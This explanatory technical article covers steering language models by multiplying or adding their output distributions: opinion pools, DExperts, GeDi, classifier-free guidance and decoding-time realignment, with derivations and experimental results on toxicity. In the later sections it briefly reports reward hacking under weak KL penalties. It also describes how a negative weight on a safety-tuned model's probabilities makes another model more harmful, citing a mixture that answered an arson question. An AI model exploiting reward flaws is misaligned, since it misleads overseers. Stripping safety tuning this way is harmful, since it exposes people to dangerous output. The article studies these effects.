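# Steering language models by multiplying their output distributions

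## What does it mean to multiply language models together?

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. One way to change what it writes is to run a second model beside it. At each step, a program multiplies the two models' probabilities for each possible next piece, rescales the results so that they add up to one, and picks the next piece from the new distribution. The first model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same.

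Written instructions and fine-tuning are more obvious ways to change a model, but both have drawbacks. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, point out that written instructions are vague about degree and can backfire. Telling a model not to mention cats, for example, may make it more likely to mention them. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples, needs data specific to the desired trait, and the strength of the trait can only be set implicitly through that data. With multiplication, a developer can set the strength explicitly and adjust it while the model runs.

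### From scores to words

Language models read and write in tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, the logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Writing *z(t)* for the logit of token *t*, and letting *s* run over the whole vocabulary:

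$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z(t)}}{\sum_s e^{z(s)}}$$

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2.00, 1.49 and 1.08. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 4.44 and 2.94, and dividing each by the total, 14.77, gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Adding the same constant to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, because *e* to any power is positive.

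The program writes by sampling. It draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A paragraph takes a few hundred draws.

### The formula

Take several models and write *p_k(t)* for the probability that model *k* gives to token *t* after the text so far. Give each model a mixing weight *w_k*. The geometric mixture of the models is

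$$p(t) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_k p_k(t)^{w_k}, \qquad Z = \sum_s \prod_k p_k(s)^{w_k}$$

For each possible next token, the program raises each model's probability to the power of that model's weight and multiplies the results. It then divides by a normalizer, *Z*, so that the new probabilities add up to one. It has to recompute *Z* at every step because the models' probabilities change with the text.

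The same operation looks simpler in logits. Each *p_k(t)* is *e* to the power *z_k(t)*, divided by a total that is the same for every token. Raising this to the power *w_k* multiplies the logit by *w_k*, and multiplying across models adds the exponents. The totals do not depend on the token, so they cancel when *Z* rescales everything. What remains is

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_k w_k z_k\Big)$$

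So multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding logits, which is what programs do in practice. The models must share a vocabulary, since otherwise there are no matching scores to add. Every model in the product also has to run, which takes most of the compute. Dekoninck and colleagues cut the number of model calls by up to 64% by using the faster models to propose several tokens ahead and the slower one to check them in a single pass.

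The models in the product have different roles. The base model is the model to be steered. An expert is trained on examples of the desired text or behaviour and has a positive weight. A safety model is an expert trained to refuse harmful requests, or one trusted because of its training data. An anti-expert is either a model trained on undesired text or an untuned model. It has a negative weight, so the product is divided by its probabilities.

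Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Detoxifying Text with MARCO*, used all of these roles except the safety model. Their base was BART, a model that fills gaps in text. They tuned one copy, the expert, on a million non-toxic online comments and another, the anti-expert, on 100,000 overtly toxic ones. They combined the three models as softmax(*z* + α₁*z*⁺ − α₂*z*⁻), where *z*, *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the logits of the base, expert and anti-expert. The formula is adapted from DExperts, a 2021 method. If α₁ and α₂ are equal, the expert and anti-expert affect the output only through the ratio of their probabilities. The formula raises a token's weight when the expert gives it a higher probability than the anti-expert does, and lowers it when the expert gives it a lower one. Among tokens to which both give the same probability, the base model's preferences are unchanged.

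The extra models can be the same network with different prompts. Dekoninck and colleagues often used this approach. For example, their "formal" expert was the base model with an instruction to write formally.

### Three tokens, two models

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and the vocabulary again has three tokens. "Sure" opens a harmful answer, while "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" open refusals. The base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.50, and the safety model gives it 0.001. With a weight of ½ on each model, we multiply the two probabilities for each token and take the square root: √(0.50 × 0.001) = 0.022 for "Sure", √(0.30 × 0.599) = 0.424 for "Sorry", and √(0.20 × 0.400) = 0.283 for "Unfortunately". These add up to *Z* = 0.729, and dividing each by *Z* gives the mixture's probabilities.

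| Token | Base model | Safety model | Geometric mixture | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.25 |
| Sorry | 0.300 | 0.599 | 0.581 | 0.45 |
| Unfortunately | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.388 | 0.30 |

The plain average gives the harmful opening "Sure" a probability of about 0.25. No safety model could bring it below 0.25, because half of the base model's 0.50 would remain even if the safety model gave "Sure" a probability of zero. The product has no such limit. If the safety model's probability for "Sure" fell from 0.001 to 0.0001, the product's would fall from 0.031 to about 0.010. Multiplying therefore lets one model nearly rule out a token that the other considers likely, which averaging does not.

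Averaging and multiplying two models correspond to different sampling procedures. Averaging is like tossing a coin to decide which model writes the next token, as Geoffrey Hinton (1999) observed of averages in general in *Products of Experts*. Half the time the coin picks the base model, and the safety model has no influence on that token. To sample from a product with a weight of 1 on each model, both models draw a token independently and redraw until their tokens match. In the example, they match on about 26% of tries, and about one match in 520 is on "Sure". With weights of ½, the probability of "Sure" rises to the 0.031 in the table.

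Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show the same behaviour with real text in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They gave the small model GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the resulting distributions. James Baldwin is a likely completion of the second prompt but an unlikely one of the first, so he is unlikely in the product. Across a range of text-generation tasks, they found that products and similar consensus-seeking rules consistently did better than averaging.

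Multiplication can suppress good tokens as readily as bad ones. If the safety model gives a low probability to a rare technical term, the mixture will avoid the term even where it fits. Dekoninck and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to blend very different styles, so they added a "union" operator, which takes the larger of the two models' probabilities for each token and rescales the results to sum to 1.

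### Interpolation, extrapolation and the sum of the weights

The example above is an interpolation, meaning that the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The mixture's odds between any two tokens therefore fall between the two models' odds. The odds of "Sure" against "Sorry" are 5 to 3 under the base model, about 1 to 600 under the safety model, and about 1 to 19 under the mixture.

Extrapolation uses a negative weight or a weight above 1, and its result can be more extreme than any model in the product. With a weight of 2 on the safety model and −1 on the base model, the probability of "Sure" drops to about one in a million, a thousand times lower than under the safety model alone. These weights apply the difference between the two models a second time. Dekoninck and colleagues used the same weights to exaggerate a style. When asked about pandas, Llama-2-Chat-13b with an instruction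 to be formal called them "fascinating creatures". With a weight of 2 on the formal version and −1 on the plain version, the answer described the giant panda, "scientifically known as Ailuropoda melanoleuca".

The weights need not add up to 1. A sum above 1 sharpens the distribution, and a sum below 1 flattens it. For example, multiplying the base model by an identical copy, with a weight of 1 on each, moves the probabilities from (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) to about (0.66, 0.24, 0.11). Because of this effect, Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling*, a philosophical survey of ways to merge people's probabilities, reserves the name "geometric pooling" for weights that add up to 1 and calls the wider family "multiplicative".

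Whether the weights should add up to 1 depends on where the probabilities come from, according to Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. If several climate experts each put an event at 0.9 after studying the same evidence, the group should also put it at 0.9, and the weights should add up to 1. If each expert reached 0.9 from a lower starting point using separate private evidence, the group should go higher, and multiplying their probabilities with a weight of 1 each does that. Language models learn from heavily overlapping text, which seems to favour a sum of 1, but practice varies. Hallinan and colleagues set their two weights independently, so the sum could be anything. Dekoninck and colleagues divide by the sum, so the formula "child minus 0.6 adult", which they used to make a fairy tale more childish, gives weights of 2.5 and −1.5. Weights from different papers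 are therefore hard to compare directly.

### Measuring the distance between models

Much of the theory of these mixtures uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution *P* lies from another, *Q*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The divergence of *P* from *Q* is the average, over tokens drawn from *P*, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each token is under *P* than under *Q*. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is infinite if *P* can produce a token that has zero probability under *Q*.

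The divergence between two models depends on the order in which they are compared. In the three-token example, the divergence of the base model from the safety model is 2.76 nats, and in the other direction it is 0.69. The first figure is large because the base model often produces "Sure", which is very unlikely under the safety model. The second is smaller because samples from the safety model almost never contain "Sure", so the disagreement about that token contributes little. With equal weights, the mixture is closer to the safety model (0.08 nats) than to the base model (0.56 nats).

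### Opinion pools and products of experts

The formula predates modern language models. Statisticians know it as the logarithmic opinion pool, one way to merge several experts' probabilities into a single set. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys the field. One advantage of the pool, when the weights add up to 1, is that the experts can update on new shared evidence before or after pooling, with the same result, as Dietrich and List explain. Averaging the probabilities lacks this property, except in special cases.

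Hinton's contribution was to train the experts together, as parts of one product, where earlier work had looked for the best weights for experts that already existed. His argument for multiplying was that an average can never be sharper than the models in it, whereas each factor in a product can enforce one constraint and leave the rest to others. In a model of sentences, one expert could make the tenses agree and another could match subject and verb in number, and only sentences that pass both would keep a high probability. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, also set out what the logarithmic pool gains. For weights that are not negative and add up to 1, and for any true distribution *P*,

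$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\text{mixture}) = \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_k) - \log\frac{1}{Z}$$

*Z* is 1 when the models are identical and smaller when they differ, so the mixture is at least as close to the truth as the models are on average. In the three-token example, it is closer by log(1/0.729), or 0.32 nats. The better of the two models may still be closer to the truth than the mixture.

Speech and translation researchers applied the same formula to n-gram models, an older kind of language model that predicts a word from counts of short word sequences. In *Normalized Log-Linear Interpolation of Backoff Language Models is Efficient*, Heafield, Geigle and colleagues credit the formula to Klakow in 1998 and already allow negative weights, which divide out a model of the wrong subject matter. They combined models of 21 collections of text and tested the result on TED talks. Multiplying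 the models gave a perplexity of 72.58, against 75.91 for averaging them, a modest improvement of about 4%. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next word, so lower is better.

Hinton's normalizer sums over every possible data item, which for sequence data means every possible sequence. Nobody can compute that sum for text. Almost all methods for language models instead normalize over the vocabulary at each token, which is easy but gives a different distribution. Elkin and Pettigrew give a small example of the same effect. Two forecasters both put "no rain" at 0.5 but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Pooling their forecasts over "rain" and "no rain" leaves "no rain" at 0.5, but pooling them over "heavy", "light" and "none" raises the probability of no rain slightly above 0.5, because the disagreement about the kind of rain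 lowers the probability of both kinds.

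## Why should a product of distributions steer a model in the right direction?

The mixture is easy to compute, but that is no reason to expect better text from it. Researchers have derived the same product in three ways: from a search for the best compromise between several models, from the mathematics of training on rewards, and from Bayes' rule. Each derivation gives the weights a different meaning and relies on different assumptions.

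### The closest compromise

Suppose a developer wants one distribution *P* that lies as close as possible to several models at once, and assigns model *k* an importance *λ_k*. If KL divergence measures closeness, the task is to minimize the sum of *λ_k* KL(*P*‖*p_k*). Dekoninck and colleagues proved that the answer is the geometric mixture with weights *w_k* = *λ_k*/*W*, where *W* is the total of the importances. The proof is short. Expanding the divergences and collecting the terms gives

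$$\sum_k \lambda_k\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_k) = W\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{\prod_k p_k(t)^{w_k}} = W\big[\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\text{mixture}) - \log Z\big]$$

*Z* does not depend on *P*, so if *W* is positive, the total is smallest when the divergence from the mixture is zero, which happens only when *P* is the mixture.

In the three-token example, with an importance of ½ on each model, the geometric mixture has a total of 0.32 nats, compared with 0.34 for the safety model alone, 0.65 for the plain average and 1.38 for the base model. The plain average does badly because it still often produces "Sure".

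The proof requires *W* to be positive and every model to give every token a probability above zero, which softmax guarantees. The resulting weights always add up to 1. To get any other sum, we can add the uniform distribution, which gives all tokens the same probability, as another member. Multiplying two models with a weight of 1 each is then a compromise in which the uniform distribution has an importance of −1. Pushing away from uniform makes the result sharper, as we saw in the last section for sums above 1.

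The importances may also vary from token to token, as long as their total stays the same. If only the model with the higher probability counts for each token, the solution is Dekoninck and colleagues' union operator. If only the model with the lower probability counts, the solution is an intersection, which takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each token and rescales the results.

Reversing the order of comparison changes the best compromise: the distribution that minimizes the weighted sum of KL(*p_k*‖*P*) is the plain average. Chan and colleagues place the product and the average in one family, using the α-divergence:

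$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\Big(1-\sum_x P(x)^{\alpha}\,Q(x)^{1-\alpha}\Big)$$

As α approaches 1 this becomes KL(*P*‖*Q*), and as α approaches 0 it becomes KL(*Q*‖*P*). For positive weights that add up to 1, the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of α-divergences to the models is a generalized mean, with τ = 1 − α:

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\Big(\sum_k w_k\,p_k(x)^{\tau}\Big)^{1/\tau}$$

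The product is the limit as τ goes to 0. The table applies the family to the three-token example with equal weights.

| Rule | τ | Tendency | Probability of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −∞ | consensus | 0.002 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | consensus | 0.003 |
| Product | 0 | consensus | 0.031 |
| Plain average | 1 | coverage | 0.25 |
| Quadratic mean | 2 | coverage | 0.31 |
| Maximum | +∞ | coverage | 0.33 |

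Rules with τ at or below 0 are consensus-seeking, so an output with zero probability under either model also has zero probability in the mixture. Setting τ above 0 favors coverage, and any output possible under one model stays possible in the mixture. The product is the mildest of the consensus-seeking rules. A developer who trusts the safety model's refusals more than anything else in either model might reasonably prefer the minimum.

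This argument explains why the mixture stays close to its members, but not why moving towards an expert should improve anything, since the same argument applies to a bad expert.

### What a tuned model reveals about its reward

Developers usually finish a chat model by training it on human preferences. A reward function *r*(*y*) gives a score to each complete response *y*, and training raises the average reward while penalizing distance from the model as it was before, called the reference:

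$$\max_P\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\,[r(y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If it is too small, the model learns to exploit flaws in the reward function and its text gets worse, a failure known as reward hacking. The algebra of the compromise proof also solves this problem. The objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence of *P* from the distribution

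$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

so this distribution is the best possible result of training. Rearranged, the formula says that log(*p*_tuned/*p*_ref) equals *r*/β minus a constant. Anyone who can run the model before and after training can therefore work out the reward, up to that constant, without ever seeing the reward function. If we treat the three tokens as complete responses and the safety model as a tuned version of the base model, the implied reward for "Sorry" is 6.9β higher than for "Sure".

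Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, used this to change the strength of the penalty after training. Training with a penalty of β/λ instead of β would multiply the exponent by λ, so the result would be

$$p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)/\beta} \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda} = p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\lambda}\,p_{\text{tuned}}(y)^{\lambda}$$

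This is a geometric mixture of the two models. It equals the reference model at λ = 0 and the tuned model at λ = 1. Mixing the base and safety models with equal weights gives the model that training with twice the penalty would have produced. A weight of 2 on the safety model and −1 on the base model corresponds to training with half the penalty.

To test this, Liu and colleagues compared mixtures with models retrained at the matching penalty. In a toy task, the reward depended only on whether a summary's length fell in a fixed range. Mixtures and retrained models earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths. The summaries also got worse as the length reward rose, so the mixtures reproduced the reward hacking too.

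A harder test used summaries of Reddit posts, with λ from 0.5 to 10 and Google's PaLM 2 model as the judge. Several mixtures with λ above 1 beat the original tuned model, and retraining confirmed that its penalty had been too strong. The win rates of mixtures and retrained models agreed well even in this range. But as λ grew, the mixtures and retrained models differed more in how often they gave the human-preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one.

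Examples from larger models show the same limit. When the chat model Zephyr-7b was asked how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at λ = 0 and advised strongly against it at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still warned the user, but words ran together. PaLM 2 was asked to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding any. It invented arguments at λ = 0.011 and did this correctly at λ = 2. At λ = 5 it copied the list and inserted stray characters.

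Liu and colleagues also suggest using the mixture to find a good penalty and then retraining once, which avoids running two models for every text. They did this with Zephyr-7b. The mixture's scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, suggested that λ = 0.5 would reduce performance only slightly. A model retrained at that penalty scored 7.23, against 7.37 for the original, and kept more of its mathematical skill.

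### Several rewards at once

The derivation extends to several tuned models, each trained from the same reference with its own reward. If the goal is to maximize a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights *λ_k*, the best distribution is

$$p(y) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1-\sum_k\lambda_k}\prod_k p_k(y)^{\lambda_k}$$

When the weights add up to 1, the reference model cancels out of the product, so only the tuned models have to run. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds on this case with a method called multi-objective decoding, which picks the token with the highest product at each step. One tuned model per objective is then enough for every user, whereas retraining would require a new model for each balance of objectives.

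Shi and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-2-7B, one to be helpful, one harmless and one humorous. With the three goals weighted equally, multiplying the models' probabilities gave 12.8% more reward overall than averaging their parameters, a common alternative that takes little compute. Retraining on the combined reward balanced harmlessness against humour better than multiplying did, but took much more compute.

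They also combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models, one of them tuned for safety. With weights of 0.75 on the coding model, 0.10 on the safety-tuned model and 0.15 on the other, the mixture beat the coding model on all four measures. Its coding score rose from 41.7 to 45.1, its score on grade-school mathematics rose from 33 to 44, and its toxicity score fell from 5 to 0.58. With nearly equal weights, toxicity was lower still, but the coding score dropped to 22.0, below that of all three models. A product can therefore do poorly on a reward even when each model does well on it separately, and the formula does not show when this will happen. The derivation also does not strictly cover this experiment, because the coding model was trained on examples, without any reward.

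### Conditioning on an attribute

Bayes' rule describes how the base model's distribution changes if we keep only texts with some attribute *a*, such as being formal:

$$p(y\mid a) \;\propto\; p(y)\;p(a\mid y)$$

The second factor is the probability, according to a classifier, that the text has the attribute. Multiplying by it gives the same distribution as letting the base model write many texts and discarding those without the attribute, which would be very slow if the attribute were rare.

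Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, applied the rule at every token. With *s* for the text so far, it reads

$$p(t\mid s,a) \;\propto\; p(t\mid s)\;p(a\mid s,t)$$

The classifier reads an unfinished text and predicts whether the finished one will have the attribute. It is trained on labelled texts cut off at every possible point, with each piece given the label of the whole text. The product can therefore favour words that make the attribute more likely later in the text. Given a line of verse ending in "fear", the program wrote "pretty" before "clear", so that the rhyme fell on the tenth syllable. On the opening lines of 154 Shakespeare couplets, 44% of its completions had the right metre and rhyme and ended a sentence, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for the base model.

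A classifier of this kind has to run separately for each candidate token, so Yang and Klein considered only the 200 likeliest. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoided the problem by building the classifier out of two language models, one for the desired attribute and one for its opposite. If the two classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(a\mid s,t) = \frac{p_{+}(s,t)}{p_{+}(s,t)+p_{-}(s,t)}$$

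where *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probabilities that the expert and the anti-expert give to the whole text so far, including the candidate token. One run of each model covers the entire vocabulary, with roughly 10,000 times less computation than a separate classifier. The comparison also cancels whatever the two models have in common. Krause and colleagues trained theirs on positive and negative film reviews. Used directly, these models tended to turn any prompt into a film review. Used as a classifier, they controlled the tone of text on other subjects, because words such as "cinematic" were likely under both.

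Bayes' rule gives the classifier's probability an exponent of 1. An exponent of 2 counts the same evidence twice. Krause and colleagues used an exponent above 1 for stronger control and called this a heuristic. Yang and Klein noted that they could do the same, but chose not to because it departs from Bayes' rule.

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, needed no classifier and no extra training. They took the attribute to be the prompt *c* itself, and used Bayes' rule to replace *p*(*c*|*y*) with *p*(*y*|*c*)/*p*(*y*):

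$$p(y)\,p(c\mid y)^{\gamma} \;\propto\; \frac{p(y\mid c)^{\gamma}}{p(y)^{\gamma-1}}$$

The same model supplies both factors, once with the prompt and once without it. The formula is the same as for realignment, with γ in place of λ and a prompt in place of a reward. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary prompting, and raising it above 1 gives the prompt more influence. In ordinary sampling, a chat model told to answer enthusiastically did not follow the instruction, but at γ = 5 its account of the Cambridge Analytica scandal began "Oh my goodness!" A developer can also steer the text away from an unwanted prompt by putting that prompt in the denominator.

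At γ = 1.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on the sentence-completion test LAMBADA rose from 73.6% to 81.3%, above the 77.9% of PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. On the trivia test TriviaQA, the same setting lowered its accuracy from 56.0% to 52.7%. When models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, a small increase in γ helped, but a large one reduced accuracy, although the answers still had the right format. Stronger attention to the prompt evidently helps when the answer is in the prompt, as in LAMBADA, and may do harm when the model has to rely on what it already knows.

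### Whole texts and imperfect experts

The compromise theorem and Yang and Klein's formula are exact at each token. The realignment formula and classifier-free guidance are exact only when they multiply the probabilities of whole texts, but in practice both methods work token by token. Sanchez and colleagues treat the whole-text and token-by-token products as proportional, which would be true only if the normalizer were the same at every step, whatever the text so far.

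The error arises because the distributions are multiplied one token at a time. A tuned model's probability for the next token already reflects the rewards of what may follow, through the average of *e*^(*r*/β) over all continuations. To imitate a penalty of β/λ, the program would need the average of *e*^(λ*r*/β). The token-level product instead raises the first average to the power λ, which generally gives a different value. The two agree at λ = 0 and λ = 1, where the mixture is one of the two models. Proxy-tuning, which applies the difference between two small models to a large one, relies on the same approximation.

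The reward derivation also assumes that training reached its optimum. This holds for any tuned model if the reward is defined as β times the logarithm of the model's probability ratio to the reference. But that reward includes every accident of training along with what the developer wanted, and raising λ amplifies both. If small defects in the tuned model grew this way, we would expect the loss of coherence seen at λ = 5 and λ = 10, though errors from the token-level approximation could also contribute.

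Shi and colleagues bound the loss caused by errors in the experts when the weights are between 0 and 1. Suppose each expert's log-probability for every response is within *L* of its optimal value, and the experts and their optimal versions all lie within a divergence *C* of the reference. The mixture then falls short of the best achievable objective by at most 2*e^C* *L*. This guarantee is weak for long texts, since an error of 0.01 nats on each of 300 tokens can add up to 3 nats, or a factor of 20 in the probability of the response.

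They also show that the KL penalty is necessary. Without it, a tuned model puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. Suppose one model always gives response A, another always gives B, and each response scores badly on the other model's reward. A third response might do fairly well on both rewards, but it couldn't be identified from the two models' probabilities. With the penalty, both models keep some probability on every response, so their product can favour the one that does fairly well on both.

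### What a negative weight means

The compromise theorem still holds with a negative weight, as long as the weights sum to a positive number. With weights of 2 on an expert and −1 on the base model, the mixture minimizes twice its divergence from the expert minus its divergence from the base model. The other generalized means do not work with negative weights, which is why Chan and colleagues assume positive ones. For example, a plain average with weights of 2 on the safety model and −1 on the base model would give "Sure" a probability of −0.498.

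The reward derivation also holds for negative weights. When λ exceeds 1, the reference's weight of 1 − λ is negative, which means a weaker penalty. A negative weight on a tuned model means training for the opposite of its reward. Shi and colleagues tried this with two versions of Alpaca-7B, one tuned for better answers and the other for safer ones. As the weights moved from (1, 0) to (5, −4), the harmlessness score fell steadily from −8.3 to −14.9, and the mixture answered a question about the best accelerant for burning down a house. Anyone with access to a safety-tuned model's probabilities can therefore use them to make another model more harmful, without training on harmful text. With weights of 5 and −4, errors of *L* in each model's log-probabilities can also add up to 9*L* before normalization.

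Dekoninck and colleagues point out that the weight loses its Bayesian meaning when the aim is to move away from an attribute. For example, suppose an anti-expert has learned exactly the base model's distribution over toxic texts. Its ratio to the base model is then proportional to the probability that a text is toxic, so weights of 2 on the base model and −1 on the anti-expert divide the base model's probability for a text by its probability of being toxic. Bayes' rule would multiply by the probability that the text is clean. The table gives the factor that each method applies to a text, including the ratio of a clean-text expert to the anti-expert, assuming that half of the base model's texts are toxic.

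| Probability that the text is toxic | Bayes' rule | Anti-expert alone | Expert and anti-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 | 99 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

An anti-expert alone favours the cleanest texts tenfold over texts that are already 90% likely to be clean, though the difference between them hardly matters. It favours a borderline text only twofold over one that is almost certainly toxic, where Bayes' rule would favour it fiftyfold. Adding an expert restores the strong penalty on toxic text but leaves the exaggerated preference among nearly clean texts. Krause and colleagues' classifier matches the Bayes column when its weight is 1, because it uses the anti-expert only to compute a probability and never divides the base model's distribution by it.

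## How much do an expert and an anti-expert reduce toxic text?

Language models learn from web pages, and they sometimes write insults, threats or slurs even after a harmless prompt. To make such text, known as toxic text, less likely, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, multiplied the base model's probability for each token by the ratio of an expert's probability to an anti-expert's, raised to a power α:

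$$p(t) \;\propto\; p_{\text{base}}(t)\left(\frac{p_{+}(t)}{p_{-}(t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

DExperts gives the base model, the expert and the anti-expert weights of 1, α and −α respectively, which add up to 1 for any α. The main toxicity experiment used α = 2. At this setting, if the expert gives a token twice the probability that the anti-expert does, the token's probability quadruples relative to tokens on which the two agree. MARCO later used the same formula with separate strengths for the expert and the anti-expert.

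The ratio can reflect toxicity even when no single word is offensive. The paper uses the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed" as an example. Neither "her" nor "his" is offensive, but "her" is more likely to begin a description of an assault. The anti-expert gives "her" a higher probability than "his", so dividing by its probabilities makes "his" more likely relative to "her".

### The DExperts experiment

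The base model was GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned other copies of GPT-2 on public comments that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary working on online abuse, had released for a competition. The anti-expert learned from about 160,000 comments that at least half of the human annotators had marked as toxic. The expert learned from about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. Both models learn the style of online comments, so that style largely cancels in the ratio of their probabilities.

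Before mixing, DExperts keeps only the smallest set of the base model's likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. It multiplies within that set and samples from the result. Without this step, a token with a base probability of 0.0001 and a ratio of 50 would have its weight multiplied by 2,500 and could compete with the likeliest words. However, the expert can only reorder the tokens in that set, so if all of them lead towards an insult, no better token is available.

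The researchers took 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from web pages, and sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. Perspective, an automatic scoring service from Jigsaw, gave every continuation a toxicity score from 0 to 1. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more, and the average of each prompt's highest score. The researchers used perplexity, computed with the larger GPT-2 XL, as a measure of fluency.

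| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Average highest score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 0.527 | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.520 | 32.6 |
| Expert alone | 0.464 | 0.485 | 40.6 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 0.428 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.363 | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 0.352 | 52.0 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.118 | 0.302 | 38.2 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.128 | 0.314 | 32.4 |

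PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activations at each step. It is so slow that it ran on only 1,000 prompts. DAPT trains the base model further on the 2% of web documents that Perspective rates least toxic. GeDi is the two-model classifier from the last section, here with an exponent of 30.

With large experts, DExperts cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 52% to 13%, while perplexity rose by about a quarter. GeDi cut it to 22% and more than doubled perplexity. A prompt counted if any of its 25 continuations was toxic, so the share of individual continuations that were toxic was much lower. If all prompts carried the same risk, 52% of prompts would correspond to about 3% of continuations, and 13% to about half a percent. Prompts differ in risk, so the true rates were higher than these estimates.

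Using the anti-expert alone means putting the base model in the expert's place, which gives weights of 3 on the base model and −2 on the anti-expert. This still reduced toxicity more than GeDi did, so a developer who has only toxic examples can use the method. But perplexity doubled and the continuations became less varied. Without an expert to cancel out the style of online comments, the method penalizes tokens for that style as well as for toxicity.

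Human raters compared continuations of 120 prompts in pairs, three raters to a pair, and could call the two equal. They picked DExperts as less toxic more often than each of the four alternatives (GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi), and judged it as fluent as GPT-2. But they picked it as less toxic only 10% more often than they picked GPT-2. Most random pairs of continuations probably contained no toxic text, which would help explain why this margin looks small next to the automatic scores.

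The experts can be much smaller than the base model. GPT-2 Small has a sixth of the parameters of GPT-2 Large, and experts of that size reduced toxicity slightly more than large ones did, though they raised perplexity somewhat. Generating a continuation took 0.09 seconds with GPT-2 Large alone, 0.19 seconds with small experts added, 0.33 seconds with large experts added, and 25 seconds with PPLM.

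The method does not need the base model's weights either. Liu and colleagues also steered Ada, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered through an interface that showed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Reweighting those tokens lowered the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 0.515 to 0.111.

The method also needs little data. Experts fine-tuned for about three minutes on training sets of only 40,960 tokens, or about 650 comments, brought the average highest toxicity score down to roughly GeDi's level. More data improved the result further.

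The same formula can control whether text sounds positive or negative, but the expert matters more here than in detoxification. With experts trained on fewer than 5,000 film reviews each and α = 3.2, the share of positive continuations rose from 50% to 94% after neutral prompts, and from 0% to 36% after prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively. With only a negative anti-expert and α = 2, the share after the latter prompts was 4%. Steering away from negative text evidently does not produce positive text, whereas in detoxification almost any text that is not toxic counts as a success.

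### Later methods and reruns

Krause and colleagues tested GeDi mainly with human raters. They used the openings of toxic comments as prompts, leaving out those that a classifier found clearly toxic or clearly harmless. On a scale from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), GeDi lowered GPT-2 XL's average rating from 1.45 to 1.17 or 1.13, depending on how they trained the guiding model. Ratings of linguistic quality did not fall. GeDi looked much less fluent in the DExperts comparison, where its perplexity was 60. Decoding may explain the difference, because Krause and colleagues always took the most likely token and penalized repetition, while Liu and colleagues sampled.

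MARCO, a method by Hallinan and colleagues, uses the product to rewrite existing toxic sentences. It hides each token in turn, compares the expert's and anti-expert's predictions for the gap, and masks the token if they differ strongly. It then generates a new sentence from the product of the base model, expert and anti-expert distributions. The base model receives the original sentence and tends to copy it, while the expert and anti-expert receive the masked version and steer the masked positions towards harmless words.

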